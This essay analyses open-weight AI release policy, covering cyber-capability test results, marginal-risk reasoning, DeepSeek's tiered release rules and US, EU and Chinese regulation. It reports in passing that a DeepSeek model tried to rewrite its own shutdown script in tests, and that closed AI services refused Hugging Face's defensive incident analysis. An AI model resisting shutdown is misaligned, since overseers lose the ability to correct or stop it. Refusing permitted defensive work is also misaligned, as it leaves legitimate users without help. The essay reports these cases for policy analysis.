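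The abilities of models already released don't establish what later models can do, because capabilities sometimes appear within one generation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a British government test in which models tried to break into a well-protected simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, at a typical cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra did the same for $168.

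The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, testing only Sol would have given a clear negative result that was soon out of date. Results for laboratory work may change more slowly, because it takes practical skill as well as good advice, but a negative result from 2025 is weak evidence about a model published in 2027.

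### Open models and hacking in 2026

The leading open models of 2026 are a good test of the 2024 conclusion about cyberattacks. In July, two government testing bodies, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking in June, and with the most capable American closed models. One test measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The other is the 32-step simulated break-in that AISI had used on GLM-5.2.

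| Model | Score on browser flaws | Complete attacks | Average step reached in the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| Leading American closed models | not listed | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |

How much Kimi K3 added depends on which models it is compared with. It was a clear step forward from GLM-5.2 and finished the whole break-in once in ten attempts, but the best closed models were better at everything it could do. Those models are the right baseline only if attackers can use them this way. For the tests, their developers had switched off some safeguards that the public versions keep on, so GLM-5.2 is probably the better baseline for a criminal whom those safeguards would stop.

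Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model built complete attacks on the same browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had built 56. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it was worried about misuse. GLM-5.3 did about as well on this test two months after the best open model had produced no complete attacks.

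Testers other than Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security firm Irregular's results are more mixed. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. In separate evaluations, leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12. Another test had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so some of the model's apparent skill may not carry over to unfamiliar software.

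The judgement that open models added little to this kind of attack was reasonable in early 2024, but it no longer looks reliable. The evidence still comes mostly from tests of what models can do, which don't measure how much damage criminals have done with them or how much they would have done without them.

### When every step is small

Judging each release by what it adds can also go wrong even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose a government allows any release that raises the risk of some harm by no more than 5 per cent. Ten models come out one after another, and each adds 3 per cent to the risk that existed just before it. All ten pass. If *R*₀ is the risk at the start, the risk after the tenth release is

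*R*₁₀ = *R*₀ × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34 × *R*₀

The total has risen by 34 per cent, although nobody approved an increase of more than 3 per cent at a time. After 24 such releases, it would have doubled.

Once a model is public, its risk counts as part of the baseline, so the next model appears to add less. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 was too big to pass a careful test of added risk, but a developer could have reached the same point through a dozen smaller releases that each passed.

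A fixed baseline avoids this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk that would exist if attackers had no language models and counts any risk above that as added by AI. If the government in the example had capped the total increase over *R*₀ at 20 per cent, it would have allowed six releases and stopped the seventh, which would have brought the increase to 23 per cent.

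But a fixed baseline gets harder to use as it gets older, since nobody can know exactly what hackers would be doing in 2030 if language models had never existed. It can also be unfair, because the seventh developer has to keep its model private even though that model adds no more risk than the first developer's did. And if a foreign release has already pushed the total past 20 per cent, the rule would block even a harmless model.

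Governments could instead set an absolute limit on what a released model can do, whatever else is available. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is close to this. A model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI judged o3 to be below the threshold, and gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, so gpt-oss was acceptable by this standard as well as by comparison with other open models. An absolute limit also prevents a long series of small increases in capability, because one of them eventually crosses it. But OpenAI's threshold still depends partly on what else is available, since it counts only help that novices would not otherwise have had. Once one model above the limit is public, blocking an equally capable one adds little protection.

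Both comparisons are therefore useful, but for different decisions. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer can still prevent. A fixed baseline shows how far all the releases together have changed the danger, which should guide how much a government spends on defence and how cautious it is about the next big jump.

A similar problem arises when two developers publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can truthfully claim that its release made no difference, because the other model would have been available anyway. A rule that assesses each release separately would therefore approve both, even though nobody would have had the capability if both developers had held back.

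Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that gradual change will give governments a chance to respond, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and governments will react strongly to the first small attack. He would rather wait for that reaction than spend political effort now on a fight over open weights that he expects to lose. This seems plausible for hacking because it is so common. Biological attacks are rare, and he admits that AI might improve a great deal before anyone tries one. A government that reacted to the first attack could also block later models, but it could not recall those already released.

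### Defence and benefits

The 34 per cent figure holds only if defences stay the same. If they improved enough to cut the risk by 3 per cent after each release, it would be about 1 per cent lower after ten releases than at the start.

Open models can contribute to that improvement. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched a service that scans code for flaws alongside GLM-5.3. In November the Israeli firm A Security tested seven models on web applications that each contained 14 planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them per run, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for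 the closed models. These figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan, but a small charity or local hospital that could not afford a security team might be able to afford a scan.

Attackers pay the same low price as defenders. Defenders gain more only if they find the flaws first and fix them, and many organisations are slow to install updates. It therefore matters who gets a model first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic staff, reports that a group of trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Publishing weights gives everyone the model on the same day. This is an argument for giving defenders access first and publishing the weights later, though it applies less to biology, where vaccines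 and safety equipment take much longer to distribute than a software update.

Defence also doesn't depend only on AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) points out that banks can block suspicious payments and that companies selling synthetic DNA can control who gets it. It concludes that there was little evidence that open models materially increased catastrophic risk, partly because even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The claim about negligible advantages is difficult to maintain for hacking after the results of 2026.

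Any decision about a release should also count its benefits, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the six-step framework does not cover. They say the benefits of open models include more innovation, research, competition and outside scrutiny, and more people having a say in how AI behaves. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

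*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) is more cautious about the safety benefits. Outsiders can find faults in an open-weight model, but without the training data they often can't work out what caused them or fix them at the source.

If a new model adds little risk because an equivalent is already public, it also adds little benefit for most hospitals and researchers, who could use that equivalent instead. A developer can't fairly count only the extra risk of its release while claiming all the benefits of open models in general. It can still claim the benefits its own model adds, such as a lower price, better performance in a neglected language, or an alternative to Chinese models for customers who don't trust them.

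### Misuse and the ability to train

Almost all of this research is about misuse, whereas a pause on AI development depends on whether other people can train stronger models. Kapoor and colleagues leave AI takeover out of their framework. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on biology and hacking but not on self-improvement, the remaining category of severe risk that OpenAI tracked. They thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous at self-improvement and that a little more training was unlikely to change this. They were probably right in 2025, but even this careful assessment didn't measure what matters most for a pause.

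A release can affect misuse risk and frontier training very differently. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, combined two known browser flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. That is worrying for anyone with an out-of-date browser, but the model does little for frontier training, because the leading laboratories have better models and a small group would still lack the chips. By contrast, a model trained without any dangerous biology might easily pass a biological misuse assessment and be just as good at writing training code.

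Llama 2 probably added more to lawful development than to misuse. Criminals could already download the leaked LLaMA, while Llama 2 gave companies a free model that they were licensed to build products on. For anyone outside Meta who wanted to use Llama 2's weights to build Llama 3, the cost of computation was a bigger obstacle than the lack of training data, which Meta had withheld. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer could not have done it without that data, but they overstate its importance, since other companies have trained strong models on text they collected themselves.

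The effect of a release on training, like its effect on misuse, can be estimated by asking what a developer would have used instead. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. If Moonshot had withheld it, Cursor could have started from DeepSeek-V3.2, which was released a month earlier and scored 1.7 points lower on Epoch AI's index. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, that is roughly six weeks of progress. Kimi's advantage in programming may have been larger, but the release probably saved Cursor months at most.

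The saving is larger when measured against a fixed baseline in which nobody had ever published weights. Cursor would then have had to pretrain its own model. At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier, repeating Kimi K2.5's training computation would have cost about $6.6 million. Cursor could easily have paid that, but it would also have needed the experiments and expertise behind the run.

How much one more release weakens a pause depends on how long the pause lasts. In the earlier example, outsiders needed nine months to reach a capability that a twelve-month pause held back, so the pause delayed it by nine months. A release that brings outsiders half a month closer reduces the delay to eight and a half months, which hardly seems a reason to withhold it. Ten such releases reduce the delay to four months. For a three-month pause, even all ten would make no difference, because outsiders would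 still need four months to catch up.

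## Who can decide not to release

A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, but it can still choose not to release its next one. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that turned out, after its release, to be able to generate sexual images of children. The official copy eventually came down, but others still circulate. Whoever approved the release could have prevented this, but no one has been able to stop the copies from circulating since.

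Chinese officials seem to see it the same way. In July 2026 they met developers to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the limits might apply only to future models, according to *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Transpacifica's commentary on the Reuters report.

The developer makes the decision unless a government makes it first, and several governments could agree to make it together.

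### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

In a description of how it trains its models, DeepSeek stated that it released all its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell them with almost no conditions. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that even the strongest models would be open (*DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, in the Russian newspaper AiF, 2026). But on 3 December the company published a 12-page summary of a new risk policy, under which it may keep some weights private.

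The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model available and the leading closed models. It doesn't use overall benchmark scores, because a model that is mediocre on average could still be the best at hacking, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. The comparison puts the model at one of three levels.

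| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval and a documented safety margin |

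A red line is a level of risk DeepSeek will not accept. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If DeepSeek can't show a margin, it may delay the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. At L2 it must also consider releasing the model in stages, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

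Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website doesn't cover publishing its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that a model could therefore be sold as a service but never become available for download.

When DeepSeek tests a model it plans to publish, it will always turn off the filters that protect its online service, because those filters don't come with the downloaded weights. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI, a safety organisation, reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them.

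The company also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of deception. A model that can deceive people but does not tend to is less dangerous than one that does. The distinction makes sense for a service, but it is less reassuring for open weights, because someone who downloads the model can train the tendency into it.

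### How strict the policy is

This is a big change from a year earlier. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no safety tests, and Transformer could not tell whether the company had skipped them or kept the results to itself. Publishing no safety results was normal in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for about 31 of them (3.6 per cent), according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report.

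But DeepSeek is judging itself. The ethics committee has at least seven members from its management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that it may invite outside experts when necessary. The people who test a model must be independent of those who manage its release, but they all work for a company that became famous by giving models away. The red lines have no fixed numbers and rest mostly on expert judgement, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its analysis of the margin. Each model's documentation must state which risks the company assessed and why it published the model, so outsiders will at least have a claim to check.

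Testing a model with its filters turned off is also a weaker test than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss after training that model for misuse. Without filters, a model may still refuse a dangerous request because of its post-training, which a determined attacker would undo.

The levels depend on what other companies have done. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the most worrying open-weight release of the year, alarmed Anthropic in August. It was much better at hacking than earlier open-weight models but not as good as the leading closed ones. On that evidence, DeepSeek's rules would have put it at L2 for hacking. Its release would have needed the committee's approval but not a documented safety margin, because closed models were more dangerous.

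Now that GLM-5.3 is public, a DeepSeek model slightly worse than it at hacking would be at L1 and go through the ordinary assessment, even though a year earlier it would have been the most dangerous open-weight model in the world. DeepSeek's rules judge a model by its marginal risk, so they have the same weakness as other marginal-risk assessments, which is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The red lines are supposed to make up for this, but DeepSeek only has to measure a model against them from L2 upwards.

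A pause by the American laboratories would subject DeepSeek to stricter rules under its own policy. If their models stopped improving, DeepSeek's would eventually catch up and move from L2 to L3, where it may publish only with a documented margin. DeepSeek has therefore promised to be most careful with its weights at that point, but it hasn't promised to stop development. The safety policies that METR (2025) compared include conditions for halting development as well as deployment, whereas DeepSeek's three levels determine only how it may release a model it has already trained.

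Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek's founder reportedly called openness an unshakeable principle, but the company qualified that principle less than five months later and could qualify the new policy just as quickly.

### Commercial reasons to publish or withhold

Developers withheld weights long before they had policies about it, often for business reasons. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but kept Muse Spark closed at its launch in April 2026. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. By December it also had an open-weight model called Muse Spark Open, which, judging by its name, is a version of Muse Spark.

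In the spring of 2026, Alibaba kept its best model private for the first time. Observers wondered whether the Chinese government was behind the decision. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai then kept publishing their strongest models, which suggested to Transpacifica that Alibaba had made a commercial choice.

OpenAI, by contrast, published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, while keeping its strongest models closed. Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* reports that the release came when free Chinese models were putting pressure on American companies. Developers may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an open-weight model and earn nothing from it directly, but a company whose free model becomes the standard can sell other services to the people who use it.

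A company that withholds its weights to make money may publish them later for the same reason. Leading developers' restraint may therefore not last if a competitor starts winning their customers with a free model. OpenAI and Meta both responded to such competition by publishing models weaker than their best ones, which gives an attacker much less than publishing the best ones would.

### Releasing in stages

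A developer can release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from the smallest in February to the largest in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and let outside researchers study the model. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the delay did little good, but OpenAI could have stopped at any point before November and kept the largest version private.

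Developers now more commonly offer a model as a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, though the twelve days between the two releases isn't long enough to learn much. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If a new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, a delay of about that length seems more sensible, and it would have to start when defenders get access rather than at a public launch.

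During the service stage, a developer can see what customers ask for and whether they find ways around the filters, but not what the model does after someone has retrained it. A staged release therefore works best together with tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Restricted release means giving the weights only to approved people. Meta tried this with the first LLaMA, which leaked in about a week. It might work better with a few companies that have good security and a contract with heavy penalties for a breach. With thousands of recipients, the developer should assume the weights will become public when deciding whether to release them.

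### From monitoring to encouragement in the United States

In 2024, the American government studied whether to restrict open weights and decided not to for the time being. President Biden had ordered the study, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments that February. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Washington think tank CNAS, Withers (2024) wrote that rising costs and growing secrecy might increase the lag between the best models and comparable open-weight ones, but the lag has shrunk since then.

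In its July 2024 report, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, but it didn't rule out restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and regularly evaluate evidence about these models, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for "leading open models founded on American values". It also said open models could become global standards in some fields, which gave them "geostrategic value" (quoted in Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). Neither the NTIA nor the Action Plan restricted anyone, but the NTIA had treated restriction as an open question, while the plan made more American open models a goal.

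California came closer to a binding rule in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Open-weight developers objected that they couldn't shut down other people's copies, and the final text limited the requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

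Another part of the bill would have mattered more for open weights, because it prohibited a developer from making a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A law meant to cover open weights has to apply before publication, as this clause did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

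The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed two years later, would also apply before publication.

### The letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, people in Washington were arguing mainly about Chinese models. According to Rogin and Frankel, these models processed close to 60 per cent of the text on the OpenRouter marketplace, almost three times their share in January. Some officials were considering whether to stop American companies from using them.

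A US ban on using Chinese models would not stop Z.ai and Moonshot from publishing their weights, or criminals from downloading them. The United States can decide whether Amazon and Meta publish a model, but for a Chinese model it can only decide who may lawfully use it within the country.

Businesses reacted quickly. On 22 July Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and 178 founders and companies published a letter against a ban. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey used open-weight models in their products. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which compares open models with the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. The signatories wrote that openness strengthens competition and "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", as quoted in the Atlantic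 Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

They had a good example in that month's attack on Hugging Face. The company wanted to use AI to work out what OpenAI's agents had done, but when it tried closed services, they blocked the work, presumably because it looked like hacking. It then used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. A ban would have made that illegal for an American company during an emergency.

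Open-weight models are only partly comparable to open-source software. A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can read the code to find the cause and send everyone a correction. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights in that way. Two years earlier, Withers had written to the NTIA that open-weight models have some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways.

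The signatories had interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft sells computing services, and Dell sells machines. Free models help their business in a way they don't help Anthropic's, though that doesn't make the signatories wrong about competition.

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on Chinese models to protect itself from cheaper rivals. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated such a ban and didn't think one would be useful, and it called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, since both opposed a ban and wanted harmless models to be open. They differed over what to do about dangerous models, which Anthropic thought governments should identify by testing, with China's participation. The Atlantic Council argues that the law should punish harmful conduct and not restrict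 the code. That is reasonable for fraud and ordinary hacking, but it is a poor approach to an attack so large that punishing the attacker afterwards would do little to make up for the harm.

Scott Alexander doubts that the fight is worth having now. In Astral Codex Ten, he grants the letter's side that open weights are the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user, and that in a future built on AI this could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". He also accepts that open weights remove any chance of keeping criminals from using the models. He concludes that governments should wait until an attack makes the danger obvious, which assumes they could then act quickly. If the attackers used an American model, the US government could stop the next American release. If they used GLM-5.3, the Chinese government would have to act, even though the attack might have been on another country.

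Waiting for visible harm is also a poor way to protect a future pause. A model can help outsiders train stronger ones without hurting anybody, so there would be no attack to react to.

### The European exemption

The European Union has the most detailed law on the subject. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts a model from the first two duties if it is released under a free and open-source licence and its weights and information about its design and use are public.

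The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it is capable enough. The developer then has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

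The licence also matters. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission took the view that a licence is not free and open-source if it sets extra conditions for companies above a certain number of users. The Llama 2 licence would not qualify, and Moonshot's probably would not either, but DeepSeek's MIT licence would.

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took at most about half as much computation as the limit, so the law wouldn't presume that they posed a systemic risk, even though Kimi K2.5 was nearly as capable as GPT-5. The fixed limit from 2024 already doesn't cover some of the models that the Act was meant to catch, unless the Commission designates them individually.

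The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, and its powers include asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That could work for a closed model, but if the model is open, the Commission could fine the company and remove only the official copy. It has the most influence before release, when a developer that wants European customers decides whether the tests are worth doing.

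A developer may decide not to license a model to people and companies based in the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images. That reduced Meta's legal exposure, but a licence can't stop a model's files from reaching Europe. If a Chinese company did the same with a dangerous model, Europeans would face the same attacks as everyone else and would have no right to use the model to defend themselves.

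### China's export controls

China's government has more power over open-weight models than any other, because most of the leading publishers are Chinese. It has sent mixed signals about them. In September 2025, a standards body under China's internet regulator published a framework that warned of the abuse of open-source models. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as a non-binding document that may preview later standards or laws. According to CNAS (2026), the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss options for foreign access to their best models, including a bar on public release. Nine days after Reuters revealed the talks, Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source.

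On 16 October, the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls. Exporting 14 of them would be prohibited, and exporting the other 26 would need a licence. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. The draft covers models trained on important Chinese data and models that meet certain technical thresholds, including 10²⁶ FLOP of training, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.

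The thresholds would catch very different models. Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of 10²⁶ FLOP to train and has half as many parameters as the limit, but a model like it could still rank in the top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro is over the parameter limit. A threshold based on rankings also rises automatically as models improve, because it always covers the ten best.

The controls would not cover access through a website or an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model), so Chinese companies could keep selling their best models abroad as a service. This exception would make sense if the aim were only to stop foreigners from misusing the models, since a service can filter requests. It would also suit a government that wants Chinese companies to earn more from their work and keep their methods in China.

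It is less clear that publishing weights counts as an export. Since 16 October, companies have had to register any export of the listed technologies in advance, even though the list is still a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports no known earlier case of this and suggests Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Registration applies to selling a technology abroad, licensing it abroad, transferring control of it to a foreigner, and anything else the ministry chooses to add. An MIT licence gives rights to everyone in the world, so officials could easily treat releasing weights under one as licensing abroad.

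Chinese authorities don't seem to have used the rule to block a release so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the registration requirement was in force. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so. CNAS saw the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights.

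If China did enforce such a rule, it would in practice ban open publication, because a file that Chinese users can download freely will be abroad within hours. To share the weights only within China, Moonshot would have to vet its Chinese customers and trust every one of them not to leak the file. Meta vetted recipients of LLaMA in a similar way and lost control of the model.

The Chinese government also has reasons to want open-weight releases to continue. American export controls limit China's supply of chips, but open weights have helped its models spread anyway. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, although a Japanese government programme had helped fund it. Singapore's national model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. This dependence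 gives China influence. China would lose that influence if it stopped releasing weights altogether, but might increase it if it could decide who got the next model.

The same article describes a possible forum for a joint decision. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its purpose is to spread Chinese AI, but its members could also agree on which models not to distribute. Without the United States, though, it couldn't bind Amazon, Google, Meta or OpenAI.

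### When one publisher is enough

Withholding a model keeps its abilities private only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. If *n* developers each have such a model, and each independently withholds it with probability *p*, the chance that none of them publishes is *pⁿ*.

The table compares the dozen or so leading open-weight developers deciding separately with their three governments, each deciding for all its own companies.

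| Chance that each one withholds | Twelve companies | Three governments |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 73% |
| 95% | 54% | 86% |
| 99% | 89% | 97% |

Even if each company is 95 per cent likely to hold back, the model is nearly as likely to be released as not. This can happen without any company being reckless. If they all judge the danger honestly but some underestimate it, the most optimistic company decides for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg have called this the unilateralist's curse.

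Developers' release decisions affect each other. Transformer warned that DeepSeek's apparent carelessness could lead American companies to ask why they shouldn't release a dangerous model if one was going to exist anyway. DeepSeek's new policy formally adopts that reasoning, because a rival's release can move a DeepSeek model down a level. Restraint can also spread. Alibaba and Tencent both released advanced models with reduced hacking abilities in 2026, before DeepSeek published its policy.

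Fewer than twelve companies can decide whether to release the weights of the most capable models. Far more people have copies of older models, but someone like a student with Llama 2 on a laptop has no frontier model to withhold. If three companies are several months ahead of all other publishers, an agreement among those three not to release their models would delay the release of equally capable ones by several months.

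Take a capability that developer A could publish today, B in two months, C in five and D in twelve.

| Who withholds | When it becomes public |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Today |
| A | In two months |
| A and B | In five months |
| A, B and C | In twelve months |
| B, C and D | Today |

C's restraint gains seven months if A and B also hold back, and nothing otherwise. C would therefore be sensible to promise to withhold its model for as long as A and B withhold theirs. The promise would give them a reason to join, and C would lose little if it failed.

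An agreement to restrict releases would be much easier to monitor than a limit on training, because companies publish weights openly and inspectors wouldn't need to look for hidden data centres. Even if someone leaked the weights anonymously, the other parties would know within days that the model was out. But they couldn't undo the release, whereas inspectors who catch a forbidden training run halfway through can stop it. The agreement would therefore depend on companies being unwilling to publish, whether because they would face penalties, because they would lose customers or chips, or because their rivals are holding back too.

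### What a delay is worth

Withholding a model delays public access to its capabilities even if someone else later publishes an equivalent. If the equivalent is equally likely to appear in one month or in six, the average delay is three and a half months. A developer who expects to be overtaken, but doesn't consider when, may feel that withholding is pointless.

The benefit of a delay depends on how people use it. A few months can help protect against hacking if defenders get the model first, as they did in the four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, the same delay would have helped much less.

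Withholding a model for three months would achieve little against biological threats, because defences take much longer to build. The developer of a biologically dangerous model would have to withhold it for much longer, and would need many more competitors to do the same.

The delay hurts everyone who would have used the model well, though they keep what they already have. A hospital that can't send records to an outside company has to keep using an older model. The loss is modest if that model is a few months behind, and it grows with the length of the delay. Japanese and Singaporean developers who build on Chinese weights would fall behind those who can afford to train their own.

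How much withholding weights helps a pause depends on who is still training. In the earlier example of a twelve-month pause, outsiders working from released weights would need nine months to reach the capability the pause held back. If the leading publishers withheld their new models and outsiders needed eleven months as a result, the pause would delay them by two more months. But DeepSeek and Moonshot would still have their own unpublished weights. If they hadn't joined the pause, they could keep training from those weights and might well reach the capability first.
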